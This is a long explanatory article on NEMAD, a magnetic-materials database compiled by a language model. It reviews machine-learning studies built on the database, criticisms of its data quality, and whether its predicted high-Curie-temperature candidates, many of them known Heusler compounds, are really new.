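NEMAD may be less repetitive than that. *Systematic Evaluation of Training Data Generation Strategies* also found that a model needed a random 77% of a much smaller dataset to reach the same standard. In the 2024 Cambridge study of Curie temperatures, accuracy was still improving when the training data ran out. But the variety of compounds seems to matter more than their number. When Long and colleagues trained on a tenth of their data, R² was 0.72 with randomly chosen compounds and 0.84 with compounds picked for being unlike the rest.

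The existing data allow better tests. NEMAD records the DOI of every entry, so anyone could split it in a way that keeps all values from one paper together. *ORCHID* (2026), a collection of measurements on the stability of materials, comes with fixed splits of this kind, and with others that keep together all compounds of the same set of elements. *ORCHID* also records where each value was first measured, because a later paper may reprint it. NEMAD's DOI identifies the article that the language model read, so splitting by DOI would not catch reprinted values.

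### Predictions at high temperatures

The models have the fewest training examples at high temperatures, the range that matters most for heat-resistant magnets. The 2024 Cambridge model, trained on about 7,200 compositions, had an average error of 41 K in cross-validation, but it too tended to underestimate the temperatures of high-temperature magnets. Of 90 compounds that the researchers picked from those with high predicted temperatures, the model's prediction was too low for 64. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of high-temperature magnets in the training data.

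Belot and colleagues found that their model's errors grew with the measured Curie temperature but showed no relationship with the predicted one. The model usually predicted too low a temperature for magnets known to have high Curie temperatures, but a compound with a high prediction was not especially likely to exceed it. For this reason, their attempt to correct the underestimates by rescaling the predictions didn't work. Someone searching for new magnets has only the predictions, so these results are a reason for caution about assuming that the real Curie temperatures of promising candidates are higher than predicted.

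They instead trained a separate model on the 967 compounds with Curie temperatures above 600 K. This raised the average Curie temperature in the training data from 293 to 825 K, so the drift towards the average caused smaller errors for high-temperature magnets. Such a model can rank compounds that are already likely to have high Curie temperatures, but it would badly overestimate a low one.

The team reported that in the first version, XGBoost's predictions were off by more than 50 K for 37% of test compounds. If half of those errors were overestimates, a compound predicted to stay magnetic up to 550 K would have roughly a one in five chance of losing its magnetism below the 500 K threshold. This estimate assumes that errors near 550 K are typical, that the compound is ferromagnetic, and that it resembles the compounds in NEMAD.

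## What have other researchers found when they used the database?

Outside groups have mostly used NEMAD as training data. Two studies tried to predict ordering temperatures more accurately, and two used the database to look for new materials. None of the four describes checking NEMAD's entries against the original articles, so their results are only indirect evidence about the quality of the data.

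### Adding the positions of the atoms

In January 2026, Schoener and colleagues at the University at Buffalo tested whether giving a model the position of every atom improves its predictions. NEMAD has no atomic coordinates, so they took them from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. They reduced each formula to its simplest form, and when the same formula appeared in both databases, they paired the structure file with the temperature from NEMAD.

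Matching by formula alone could attach the coordinates of maghemite to a temperature measured on hematite, because both are Fe₂O₃. The team therefore made a second, stricter set in which the space group also had to match. This cut the number of Curie temperatures from 8,213 to 3,821 and the number of Néel temperatures from 11,292 to 5,147.

They used both sets to train a crystal graph convolutional neural network, which works as follows:

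1. Software turns the crystal's repeating unit into a graph, with a point for each atom and a line between atoms that are close together. Each point starts with 64 numbers describing its element, and each line carries the distance between its two atoms.
2. The network updates every atom's numbers using those of its neighbours.
3. It repeats the update twice more, so that each atom's numbers also reflect atoms up to three lines away.
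4. It averages the numbers over all the atoms, which gives a list of the same length for every crystal.
5. A final layer turns this list into a temperature or a magnetic type.

In simplified form, the update in the second step is

new vᵢ = vᵢ + Σ w(dᵢⱼ) vⱼ

where vᵢ is the list of numbers for atom *i*, vⱼ is the list for a neighbour *j*, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Training determines the weighting w. Two iron atoms joined through an oxygen atom are two lines apart, so the network can learn how such a bridge affects the Néel temperature. Hematite and maghemite produce different graphs, so it can also learn to tell them apart.

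The errors fell with each stricter match:

| Training data | Mean error, Curie | Mean error, Néel | Correct magnetic type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMAD without structures (New Hampshire models) | 56 K | 38 K | 90% |
| Matched by composition | 44.7 K | 28.9 K | 93% |
| Matched by composition and space group | 37.3 K | 22.6 K | 95% |

The team also tried transfer learning, in which a network first learns a task with plenty of data and then adapts to one with less. They started from a network already trained to predict formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements. This reduced the error in predicted Néel temperature from 28.9 to 25.6 K on the larger set, but only from 22.6 to 22.0 K on the stricter one.

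### How much of the gain comes from the structures?

Each row of the table describes different compounds, so the table can't isolate the effect of the structures. The first row comes from the New Hampshire team's own article, and the other two leave out the many NEMAD alloys that have no matching structure file. If the remaining compounds are easier to predict, the error would fall even if the coordinates contributed nothing. A fair test would train a composition-only model on the same 3,821 Curie temperatures, but Schoener and colleagues don't report one.

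The comparison of magnetic types has a different flaw. The New Hampshire classifier chose among three types, including non-magnetic, but the Buffalo network has two classification outputs, so it probably separated only ferromagnets from antiferromagnets. That task is harder, and the New Hampshire classifier's accuracy on it was about 86% in the first version, so the table may understate the improvement.

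Repeated structures are a more serious problem for the temperatures. The structure database often has several files for one compound, and Schoener and colleagues acknowledge that several files can match the same NEMAD entry. When one file matched several entries, they picked one at random. Their larger set has 11,292 Néel temperatures, nearly three times the number of compounds that Burganova and colleagues had after removing duplicates, so many compounds probably appear more than once.

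The team put 80% of the data in the training set and 10% in the test set, and doesn't mention keeping all the files for a compound in the same set. If a compound has three files and one is in the test set, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. The network could then score well partly by remembering the compound.

The stricter match could make this worse. Schoener and colleagues found that the space group check reduced the variation in repeating units among files matched to the same entry from 7.51 to 0.85 square ångströms. They reasonably treat this as a reduction in noise, but it also makes the copies more alike, so a copy in the training set reveals more about the one in the test set.

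Two other studies give reason to doubt that the coordinates explain the whole gain. Burganova and colleagues added crystal symmetry and other structural information to models trained on NEMAD and saw no measurable improvement, although they used decision trees, which can't use the structure as fully as a graph network. Abedi Orang and colleagues built graphs from chemical formulas alone, with one point per element, and raised R² for Curie temperatures from 0.87 to 0.91, so a graph network can help even without coordinates.

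Schoener and colleagues also tested their Néel temperature networks on MAGNDATA, which contains mostly antiferromagnets. They report that the median error on MAGNDATA was comparable to the mean error on their own test data, and conclude that the networks should work on new materials. But a few very large errors can raise a mean while barely changing a median, so similar figures could hide a real loss of accuracy. The team also doesn't describe removing compounds that were in both MAGNDATA and their own data. Networks first trained to predict formation energy did slightly worse on MAGNDATA than those trained from scratch.

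Structure affects magnetism, so some of the improvement is probably real. Splitting the data by compound and comparing against a composition-only model on the same split would show how much.

### Which features drive the predictions?

In August 2025, a group at Penn State Abington and the University of Delaware used the first version of NEMAD to compare algorithms for predicting Curie temperature from chemical composition alone. Their paper, *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials*, reports that Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest, performed best. Extra Trees picks the cut-off for each yes-or-no test at random instead of searching for the best one. This makes the individual trees less accurate but also less alike, so more of their errors cancel out in the average.

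Extra Trees reached an R² of 0.87, against 0.85 for both a random forest and XGBoost. Its mean absolute error is 51 K in the table of results and 54 K in the text. The researchers also report a cross-validated R² of 0.85, which they attribute in one place to removing about 4% of the samples below 300 K and in another to removing two groups of compounds that the model predicted badly. They describe the second step as an improvement, although R² was already 0.87 with all the compounds.

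The group then tested the model on a separate collection of Curie temperatures. R² fell to 0.71, and the mean error rose to 91 K, from 51 K on NEMAD's own test compounds. The higher error is a better guide to how the model would perform on other data.

They used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features, to see which features most influenced the model's predictions. Suppose the average prediction is 350 K and the model predicts 800 K for an iron-rich alloy. SHAP might attribute 250 K of the difference to the share of iron, 150 K to the average magnetic moment and 50 K to everything else. In their analysis, the average magnetic moment had the most influence, and the shares of iron and cobalt also ranked high. Itani and colleagues had found much the same.

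A large spread in the number of f electrons, which is typical of compounds that mix rare earths with other elements, usually lowered the predicted temperature. This fits how rare-earth magnets usually work, with iron or cobalt providing most of the resistance to heat and the rare earth making the magnet hard to demagnetise. However, SHAP only describes how the model's inputs affect its predictions and doesn't test a physical cause.

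The group also sorted the compounds into four clusters with similar features and trained a separate model on each:

| Main contents of the cluster | Compounds | R² | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, cobalt and rare-earth compounds | 4,744 | 0.80 | 87 K |
| Oxides, many with manganese and lanthanum | 4,826 | 0.58 | 100 K |
| Manganese and nickel alloys | 2,730 | 0.73 | 89 K |
| Carbon-rich compounds | 760 | 0.38 | 139 K |

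Predictions for the iron and cobalt compounds, which matter most in the search for permanent magnets, had the best R². The group suggests that the magnetism of oxides is hard to predict from composition because it depends on small distortions of the crystal and on interactions through oxygen atoms.

The errors in this table are hard to reconcile with the main result. Weighted by cluster size, they average about 95 K, nearly twice the error of the single model trained on everything. Smaller training sets would explain some of the difference, but the group doesn't discuss it and concludes, contrary to its own numbers, that separate models improve performance.

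### A search for frustrated magnets

Burganova and colleagues used NEMAD in October 2026 to look for frustrated magnets, materials in which the magnetic interactions can't all be satisfied at once. The simplest case is a triangle of three atoms whose magnetic moments each tend to point opposite to their neighbours. Once two point in opposite directions, the third must be parallel to one of them. Frustration can keep a material from ordering magnetically until it is very cold. Physicists study such materials for unusual quantum states, and one gadolinium compound has served as a refrigerant down to 0.16 K.

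The frustration ratio f is calculated from the Curie–Weiss and Néel temperatures. Few compounds in NEMAD have both values, so the team trained one model to predict each temperature and calculated f from the two predictions.

Burganova and colleagues first cleaned the data, because they could not rule out errors or omissions by the language model. They tidied the names, averaged repeats and discarded compositions with conflicting values. This left 3,942 compounds with a Néel temperature and 2,378 with a Curie–Weiss temperature. Much of the reduction from 33,000 records would have happened even with perfect data, since most ferromagnets have no Néel temperature. The researchers don't report how many compositions they discarded because of conflicts, so the totals can't be used to calculate an error rate.

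For Néel temperatures, the model trained on the whole cleaned set had an R² of 0.73 and a mean error of 43 K. The New Hampshire team's revised model did better, with 0.83 and 38 K, though on different test compounds. For Curie–Weiss temperatures, R² was 0.63 and the mean error was 63 K. Training on one chemical family at a time sometimes helped; for rare-earth oxides, R² for Néel temperatures reached 0.83. The researchers tried several ways of dividing the data and used those that gave the best results, so these top scores may be slightly too high.

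The team also tested accuracy on unfamiliar compounds by separating out the roughly 4% of test compounds least like the training data. For these, R² for Néel temperatures was 0.12, compared with 0.77 for the rest, and the mean error was 69 K instead of 43 K. The figures are rough because the unfamiliar group had only about 34 compounds, but a search for new magnets depends on predictions for compounds like these.

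The team applied its models to about 67,000 compounds from the Materials Project. To avoid choosing compounds on the strength of shaky predictions, they ranked them by a more cautious ratio:

f_cons = (|θ| − σ_θ)/(T_N + σ_N)

Here θ is the predicted Curie–Weiss temperature and T_N is the predicted Néel temperature. The two σ values measure how much ten separately trained models disagreed about each. For example, if θ is −400 K, T_N is 50 K, and the σ values are 40 K and 10 K, the plain ratio is 8 and the cautious one is 6. The team required at least 5, limited the overall uncertainty, and was left with 20 candidates.

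Three of the 20 turned out to be known frustrated magnets:

| Compound | Néel temperature, predicted / measured | Curie–Weiss temperature, predicted / measured | Ratio f, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba(Cr₅S₈)₂ | 56 / 63 K | −636 / −650 K | 11.4 / 10.3 |
| Sr₂YOsO₆ | 47 / 53 K | −417 / −345 K | 8.9 / 6.4 |
| Sr₂ScOsO₆ | 46 / about 92 K | −385 / about −606 K | 8.5 / 6.6 |

The measured temperatures in the last row are calculated from the relative errors that Burganova and colleagues printed, because the temperatures they printed for this compound repeat those of Sr₂YOsO₆ and don't fit the errors. The corrected values make the result less impressive. The model predicted half the true Néel temperature and also underestimated the strength of the interactions, and the ratio came out roughly right because the two mistakes partly cancelled.

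Another candidate, Sr₂FeMoO₆, is almost certainly a mistake. It is a well-studied ferrimagnet that keeps its magnetic order up to about 415 K, so a ratio of 5 would require a Curie–Weiss temperature above 2,000 K. Burganova and colleagues cite reports that misplaced atoms cause some frustration in it, but this is much weaker than the frustration their ratio is meant to detect.

These compounds also suggest that NEMAD has gaps. The New Hampshire team had excluded every composition listed there from its search, yet researchers had already published measurements on several of the 20. The 2010 paper on Ba(Cr₅S₈)₂ appeared in the *Journal of Solid State Chemistry*, published by Elsevier, whose articles the team processed. Either NEMAD lacked the compound or the comparison missed it because of how its formula was written.

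Burganova and colleagues found no published work on the magnetism of nine other candidates. Six of these are oxides of strontium, calcium, titanium and manganese that differ only in their proportions, so they are closer to one idea for an experiment than six. The team describes the candidates as priorities for further study but has not made or measured them.

### A search for soft magnetic alloys

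The other search, also from October 2026, was for soft magnets without rare earths. Soft magnets form the cores of motors and transformers, where the magnetisation must reverse many times a second with little energy loss. That requires low coercivity, and permanent magnets need high coercivity, so a successful search would give engineers better cores but no replacement for neodymium magnets.

*Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys*, by researchers at Merrimack College and the University of Chicago, used the 1,736 NEMAD records that include both a Curie temperature and a coercivity. Because the coercivities cover a wide range, the model predicted their logarithms. With no composition in both the training and test sets, R² was about 0.60 for Curie temperature and 0.59 for the logarithm of coercivity.

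The model's coercivity predictions were off by a factor of about four on average. Coercivity values for the same composition in NEMAD typically differ by a similar factor, so a model given only composition may not be able to do much better. The model gave a lot of weight to samarium and neodymium, which are typical of hard magnets, and to phosphorus and boron, which are common in soft, glassy alloys. The researchers conclude that the model partly recognises families of material and has not learned what makes a particular sample easy to demagnetise.

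They also gave a range for every prediction. To choose its width, they measured the trained models' errors on compositions they had set aside and found the size that only about 10% of the errors exceeded. For the final models, this was 277 K in either direction for Curie temperature and a factor of 16 for coercivity. In repeated tests of the method, about 91% of the reported values fell within the predicted ranges, close to the intended 90%.

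The researchers then generated 20,000 random mixtures of iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, aluminium and silicon. Eleven had a predicted Curie temperature above 1,000 K and a predicted coercivity below 100 oersteds. The best of these had a predicted Curie temperature of 1,070 K, with a range from 793 to 1,347 K. None of the eleven met both limits across the whole range of its predictions.

More alloys passed at lower temperature limits. With the same coercivity limit and a filter that removed mixtures too unlike the training data, 899 passed at 500 K, 127 at 600 K, three at 650 K and none at 700 K. The top-ranked alloy at 600 K is about 47% iron, 24% cobalt and 19% nickel, with some silicon and aluminium. Its predicted Curie temperature is 940 K, and the lower end of the range is 663 K.

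Iron alone stays magnetic up to 1,043 K, so it isn't surprising that mixtures of iron and cobalt exceed 600 K. The failure at 700 K shows how wide the ranges are and is only weak evidence against the alloys. The ranges may be too narrow, because a typical generated mixture was nearly six times as far from the nearest training composition as the compounds used to set the ranges were.

The researchers checked the general chemistry with density functional theory calculations, which gave strong magnetic moments for iron and for three ordered compounds of iron and cobalt. They also simulated heating and recorded the temperature at which the magnetisation fell to a tenth of its starting value. This was about 1,110 K for iron and 655 K for nickel, reasonably close to the measured Curie temperatures of 1,043 and 627 K. For an equal mixture of iron and cobalt, it was 1,245 K.

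The researchers simulated none of the 127 candidates, and neither of their methods gives a coercivity. They did run calculations on three more-complex alloys similar to the candidates, each in two crystal structures. But the two versions of each alloy had slightly different compositions, so the results don't show which structure is more stable. The calculations support looking for magnets among iron–cobalt alloys, which metallurgists already knew were promising.

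### Criticism and the quality of the data

Lu (2026), in *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, objects that developers of such databases, if they check them at all, have a second language model read the same sentences. Lu's example is NEMAD's journal article. But in the first version of that paper, Itani and colleagues describe reviewing 200 records by hand. They may have changed the check, or added another, when they revised the paper.

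Lu instead stores the source sentence with every value, so that anyone can verify the value without searching the article. NEMAD gives only the article's DOI. Lu built a database of 3,137 superconductor records this way and had two other language models compare 500 of them with the full papers. The first model confirmed both the value and the compound in 93.4% of records, and the second in 91.8%. Both models came from the same company and their results differed on some records, so NEMAD's smaller check by people is arguably more trustworthy.

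Lu found kinds of mistakes that could easily occur in NEMAD too. One record listed a transition temperature of 6.5 K for films that, according to the source paper, did not superconduct down to 6.5 K. Another assigned a value for a whole family of compounds to a single member. Lu also found that calculated values were concentrated among the highest transition temperatures. The database marked 6% of all records as calculated, but 41% of those at 250 K or above.

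Much of that pattern comes from hydrides, a group of superconductors with many theoretical predictions. Lu warns that the rates apply only to this database. But anyone who sorts NEMAD by Curie temperature faces a similar risk, because wrongly high values move to the top of the list, where people look first.

*MagTrace* instead criticizes NEMAD for recording at most the kind of magnetic order. The database omits the propagation vector, which describes how a magnetic pattern repeats through the crystal and which researchers need to set up calculations for many antiferromagnets. This omission matters less for a simple ferromagnet, whose moments all point the same way. The entries are also not updated after the language model extracts them, even if later experiments revise the result.

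The outside results for Curie temperatures are fairly encouraging. Models trained on NEMAD reach an R² of 0.85 to 0.87, close to the 0.87 that Abedi Orang and colleagues got from hand-checked data and well above their 0.66 from text-mined data. Near-identical alloys in the training and test sets probably raise the NEMAD scores. The Extra Trees model had an error of 91 K on a separate collection, almost the same as the 90 K that Belot and colleagues got by training on one existing table of experimental values and testing on another. By that rough comparison, NEMAD is about as useful for training as the earlier tables, and it covers far more compounds.

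The data for the other properties look weaker. Models scored lower on Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures even after cleaning, perhaps because antiferromagnets are harder to predict rather than because the extraction was worse. Coercivities remain of limited use without details of each sample. A model can average out scattered errors across thousands of entries, so a good score doesn't mean that any single entry is reliable.

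## What are the 25 high-temperature compounds, and are they new?

The abstract of the revised version mentions 25 ferromagnetic candidates but doesn't name them. The compounds named below come from the first version, where Itani and colleagues listed 22 of their 62 candidates with predicted Curie temperatures. Some of these may not be among the 25. More than half of the 22 have the composition of Heusler compounds, a family of magnets studied for over a century. Researchers had measured the Curie temperatures of at least six before NEMAD existed, and one of these loses its magnetic order far below the 500 K threshold.

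### Screening the Materials Project

For the first version, the team worked as follows:

1. They downloaded the compounds that the Materials Project marks as magnetic, with the composition, magnetic type and stability of each.
2. They removed the compounds already in NEMAD.
3. They ran their classifier on the rest and kept a compound only if the predicted type agreed with the Materials Project's label. This left 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets.
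4. They predicted the transition temperatures of these 839 compounds.
5. They kept a ferromagnet if XGBoost and the neural networks both predicted a Curie temperature above 500 K, and an antiferromagnet if XGBoost predicted a Néel temperature above 100 K. This left 62 and 19.

Stability matters because a database of calculated compounds can include some that nobody could make. To assess it, the Materials Project compares a compound's energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds containing the same elements in the same proportions. If the mixture has lower energy, the compound tends to break up into it, although a compound with only slightly more energy than the mixture may still survive in practice. The team's poster describes the downloaded compounds as stable but doesn't give the energy limit they used.

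The third step depends on each compound's magnetic type, which the New Hampshire team had only because the Materials Project had calculated it. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* leaves magnetic type out of its screening because that information isn't available for an alloy that nobody has made.

About 10% of the 602 ferromagnets passed the 500 K threshold. In NEMAD, 22% of the ferromagnetic compositions have Curie temperatures above 600 K, so the compounds left for screening seem to have had lower Curie temperatures overall. This would make sense if experimenters had already measured many of the iron-rich and cobalt-rich alloys, which tend to have high Curie temperatures, and the second step had removed them.

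The standard for antiferromagnets was lower, since a high enough prediction from one model qualified a compound. The first version prints nine of the 19, and for four of those nine the neural networks predicted a Néel temperature below 100 K. One of the four is TiFeO₃, the formula of ilmenite, a common mineral and the main ore of titanium. Ilmenite's Néel temperature is a little under 60 K. The neural networks predicted 60 K, but TiFeO₃ made the list because XGBoost predicted 137 K.

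### The 22 named ferromagnets

These are the predicted Curie temperatures from the first version, in kelvin:

| Candidate | Neural networks | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ga₃Fe₄Co₈Si | 1,151 | 1,157 | 1,010 |
| FeCo₂Ge | 1,051 | 1,068 | 999 |
| GaFe₂Co₄Si | 1,042 | 1,013 | 1,007 |
| MnCo₂Si | 823 | 991 | 662 |
| AlFeCo₂ | 912 | 928 | 907 |
| MnCo₂Ge | 767 | 900 | 803 |
| MnCo₂Sn | 802 | 798 | 767 |
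| MnAlCo₂ | 805 | 757 | 700 |
| Mn₂GaCo₄Ge | 804 | 722 | 658 |
| MnCo₂Sb | 617 | 691 | 672 |
| MnGaCo₂ | 740 | 668 | 648 |
| NbAlCo₂ | 770 | 609 | 605 |
| TaAlCo₂ | 729 | 609 | 516 |
| Fe₃Co₃Si₂ | 1,042 | 939 | 913 |
| AlFe₃C | 697 | 784 | 669 |
| Sr₆(CoO₃)₅ | 642 | 746 | 620 |
| VFeCoGe | 609 | 710 | 729 |
| LiFeRh₂ | 636 | 690 | 577 |
| Fe₃RhN | 677 | 689 | 625 |
| Fe₃PdN | 646 | 673 | 622 |
| Ba(FeO₂)₂ | 660 | 659 | 658 |
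| Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ | 734 | 655 | 643 |

None of the 22 contains a rare earth. Sixteen contain cobalt, and three contain rhodium or palladium.

The compounds in the first 13 rows all have the proportions of a Heusler compound, X₂YZ, in which X and Y are transition metals and Z comes from the groups on the right of the periodic table. In each, half of the atoms are cobalt, a quarter are iron, manganese, niobium or tantalum, and the last quarter are elements such as silicon, aluminium or gallium. Ga₃Fe₄Co₈Si, for example, is Co₂FeGa with a quarter of the gallium replaced by silicon.

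The family is named after Fritz Heusler, who discovered in 1903 that Cu₂MnAl is ferromagnetic (Rambabu, Anusree and colleagues, 2022, *Anomalous transverse effects in nodal line compounds Co2TaX (X = Al, Ga)*). The discovery was surprising because copper, manganese and aluminium are not ferromagnetic on their own. The crystal is a stack of small cubes with an X atom at every corner. Y and Z atoms alternate at the cubes' centres in all three directions, like the dark and light squares of a chessboard. In real samples, some atoms swap places, and this disorder can weaken the magnetism.

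Research on the cobalt and manganese members goes back at least to *Magnetic and chemical order in Heusler alloys containing cobalt and manganese* (1971). In *Slater-Pauling Rule and Curie-Temperature of Co2-based Heusler compounds* (2005), Fecher, Kandpal and colleagues plotted the measured Curie temperatures of the known Heusler compounds, using data from handbooks from 1988 and 2001. They identified the cobalt-based compounds as having the highest Curie temperatures in the family.

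### Predictions and measurements

The accepted Curie temperatures of five cobalt–manganese compounds on the list are decades old, and reports differ by only a few kelvin. Rambabu and colleagues also cite an earlier measurement on Co₂TaAl, which appears in the team's table as TaAlCo₂. The last three columns show how far each prediction was above or below the measured value:

| Compound | Measured | XGBoost | Neural networks | Random forest |
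|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co₂MnSi | 985 K | +6 K | −162 K | −323 K |
| Co₂MnGe | 905 K | −5 K | −138 K | −102 K |
| Co₂MnSn | 829 K | −31 K | −27 K | −62 K |
| Co₂MnGa | 694 K | −26 K | +46 K | −46 K |
| Co₂MnAl | 693 K | +64 K | +112 K | +7 K |
| Co₂TaAl | 260 K | +349 K | +469 K | +256 K |

XGBoost's average error on the five manganese compounds was 26 K, less than half its average on the test compounds. It also put the silicon, germanium and tin compounds in the right order and correctly placed the gallium and aluminium ones below them. This is good evidence that the model can interpolate within a well-studied family.

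The random forest's training data probably either lacked Co₂MnSi or had the wrong temperature for it. The model's predictions for Co₂MnSi and Co₂MnGe were within about 6 K, which is typical of data a model has already fitted and could suggest that it was trained on these compounds. But the random forest predicted only 662 K for Co₂MnSi. Each tree in a random forest normally grows from a sample containing about 63% of the training compounds, so if the training data had included Co₂MnSi at 985 K, about 63% of the trees would have predicted a value close to that. The remaining trees would have had to average about 107 K to bring the forest's average down to 662 K, which is hard to believe for a compound that is half cobalt. The other four compounds may still have been in the training data, since the forest's predictions for them were closer.

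All three models are clearly wrong about Co₂TaAl. They predict a Curie temperature above 500 K, but the measured value is about 260 K (−13 °C), so the compound is not ferromagnetic at room temperature.

Like the models, a quantum-mechanical calculation by Rambabu and colleagues overestimated the Curie temperature of Co₂TaAl. It gave 560.7 K, using the mean-field approximation, which tends to give values that are too high. The calculated magnetic moment was also too high, at 1.99 Bohr magnetons per formula unit against a measured 1.50. Rambabu and colleagues suggest that atoms in the sample had swapped places. If so, a better-ordered sample might have a Curie temperature somewhat above the measured 260 K, but probably still far below 500 K, because the calculated value for the gallium version, Co₂TaGa, was also much too high. Rambabu and colleagues calculated 556.3 K for that compound, and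 another group measured 300 K.

A rule from the 2005 paper does better here than any of the models. Fecher and colleagues start from the magnetic moment M of one formula unit, which for these compounds is

M = N − 24

in Bohr magnetons, where N is the number of valence electrons in the four atoms. They found that the Curie temperature rises roughly in proportion to M. Co₂FeSi has 30 valence electrons, which gives M = 6, and they measured its Curie temperature as 1,100 K, or about 183 K per Bohr magneton. Co₂MnSi has 29, so M = 5 and the estimate is 917 K, or 68 K too low. Co₂TaAl has only 26, so M = 2 and the estimate is about 370 K. That is still too high by more than 100 K, but it is on the right side of the 500 K threshold.

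The team's models predicted 605 to 770 K for Co₂NbAl, but the real value is probably below 500 K, like Co₂TaAl's. The two compounds have the same number of valence electrons, and niobium is directly above tantalum in the periodic table.

The team's features include each compound's average group in the periodic table, which is closely related to the number of valence electrons, so the models could use this information. But each model had to fit some 8,000 ferromagnets of every kind, while the rule covers a single family. Direct calculation can also work well within this family. *Understanding the trend in the Curie temperatures of Co2-based Heusler compounds* reports very good agreement between calculated and measured temperatures for nine compounds in the family, including Co₂MnSi, Co₂MnSn and Co₂MnAl.

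### Were the compounds "previously unrecognized"?

Potier's phrase could mean that nobody had made the compounds, that nobody knew they were magnetic, or that nobody knew they stayed magnetic at high temperatures. All three are false for the five manganese compounds. Co₂TaAl was also a known magnet, but it doesn't stay magnetic at high temperatures. Researchers had measured the magnetic moment of Co₂FeGe, another compound on the list, by 2005.

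In total, seven of the 22 compounds have published magnetic measurements, and a full search would probably find more. Each accurate prediction for a known magnet supports the model but weakens the claim of discovery.

The team had removed everything already in NEMAD, so it is odd that these compounds reached the list. Co₂MnSi, for example, is one of the most studied Heusler compounds. At least two explanations are plausible.

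The comparison may have failed because NEMAD stores formulas as text, and the same compound can be written in more than one way. The Materials Project lists elements in order of electronegativity, which gives MnCo₂Si, while physicists write Co₂MnSi.

NEMAD may also in fact have lacked them, since the first version required a transition temperature. Many recent papers on Co₂MnSi concern thin films for electronics, and their authors have no reason to measure a Curie temperature that has been in handbooks for decades. They would usually quote it in the introduction, a section the team left out. The original measurements are in articles from the 1970s and earlier, which the team's XML parser may not have been able to read.

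Such gaps may be most common for the most familiar magnets, because authors rarely measure again what everyone already knows.

### From 62 candidates to 25

The phrase in the announcement refers to the revised version's 25 candidates, and it may fit them better than it fits the 62. Under the looser inclusion rule, a paper that reports only the magnetisation of a Co₂MnSi film would add the compound to NEMAD, and the second screening step would then remove it from the candidates.

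The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. The ferromagnetic list shrank by 60%, from 62 to 25, and the antiferromagnetic list by 32%, from 19 to 13. People mostly measure coercivity, remanence and magnetisation on ferromagnets, so the looser rule should have added more ferromagnets than antiferromagnets to the database and removed more of them from the lists.

Removing familiar compounds can't fully explain the drop from 62 candidates to 25 unless many of the 40 unprinted ones were also familiar, because taking out the seven with known measurements would leave 55. The team also retrained the models on the larger database, which could have moved predictions near 500 K across the threshold in either direction. They may have tightened the criteria, although requiring the random forest to agree wouldn't have removed any of the 22 printed compounds, since it predicted more than 500 K for all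 of them. The new predictions could also have added compounds, so the 25 may not all be among the 62.

It is therefore unclear whether MnCo₂Si, MnCo₂Ge and MnCo₂Sn are still on the list. If they are, the claim of novelty is wrong for those three compounds. Otherwise, the list has lost its best-supported members, and the agreement with experiment in the table above is weaker evidence for the remaining predictions.

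### Predictions close to 500 K

The abstract treats 500 K as a sharp line, but the predictions are not sharp enough for that. In the first version, XGBoost's root mean square error for Curie temperatures was 105 K. If the errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 100 K, the chance that a compound with predicted temperature T really loses its order below 500 K is

P = Φ((500 − T)/100)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a prediction of 520 K, z is −0.2 and the chance is 42%.

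The real errors are mostly small, with a few very large ones, and Itani and colleagues fitted exponential curves to them. The second column below uses an exponential curve with their mean absolute error of 62 K, and assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally common:

| Predicted Curie temperature | Chance of being below 500 K, bell curve | Chance of being below 500 K, exponential curve |
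|---|---|---|
| 520 K | 42% | 36% |
| 550 K | 31% | 22% |
| 600 K | 16% | 10% |
| 700 K | 2% | 2% |

The choice of curve makes little difference for a compound near the threshold. At 520 K, the prediction is only somewhat better than a coin toss.

XGBoost and the neural networks both put all 22 printed compounds at 609 K or higher, so none is that close to 500 K. Under the bell curve, the expected number below 500 K is less than one. But Co₂TaAl is already known to be below 500 K, and Co₂NbAl may well be too. Under either curve, the probability of an error as large as XGBoost's 349 K for Co₂TaAl is less than 1 in 500, so the errors on screened compounds probably have a longer tail than these estimates assume.

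Picking the highest predictions from a long list is part of the reason. Suppose 50 of the 602 ferromagnets have real Curie temperatures of 450 K. If the prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 K, about 15 of the 50 would have predictions above 500 K and become false candidates. Requiring two models to agree removes some of these, but only where the models make different mistakes. XGBoost and the neural networks learned from the same data and features, and both were wrong about Co₂TaAl.

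The predicted type of magnetism could also be wrong. In testing, about one in ten of the compounds that the classifier labelled ferromagnetic were something else. The label is especially doubtful for the iron oxide Ba(FeO₂)₂, because the magnetic moments of iron atoms linked through oxygen usually point in opposite directions. All three models put its Curie temperature at 658 to 660 K, but their agreement is worthless if the compound is an antiferromagnet.

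### Making and measuring a candidate

As of December 2026, there were no known reports of anyone making or measuring one of the candidates because of NEMAD, though a laboratory may have done so without publishing. The later studies that used the database have all been computational.

The easiest check is to search the literature, including old handbooks, for each formula with its elements in every order. That alone would have shown that the manganese compounds and Co₂TaAl on the printed list were already known. The next step is to make and test the compound in a laboratory. If it is metallic, researchers usually melt the elements together under argon, then heat the sample for days so that the atoms settle into their places. They check the structure by X-ray diffraction, then heat the sample and measure its magnetisation until the magnetisation drops.

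Fecher and colleagues, for example, studied Co₂FeSi. Earlier experimenters had reported a magnetic moment of 5.9 Bohr magnetons and a Curie temperature above 980 K. The rule gave a moment of 6 and a Curie temperature clearly above 1,000 K. The group examined new samples, confirmed the Heusler structure with X-rays, and measured a moment of 5.97 at 5 K and a Curie temperature of 1,100 ± 20 K.

High Curie temperatures are also easy to get wrong in the laboratory. A sample containing 1% of unreacted iron stays slightly magnetic up to 1,043 K, even if the rest of the sample loses its magnetism at a lower temperature, so the experimenter has to show that the signal is too strong to come from an impurity. Manganese, iron and cobalt are also hard to tell apart with X-rays because they have almost the same number of electrons, so a routine check can miss atoms that have swapped places.

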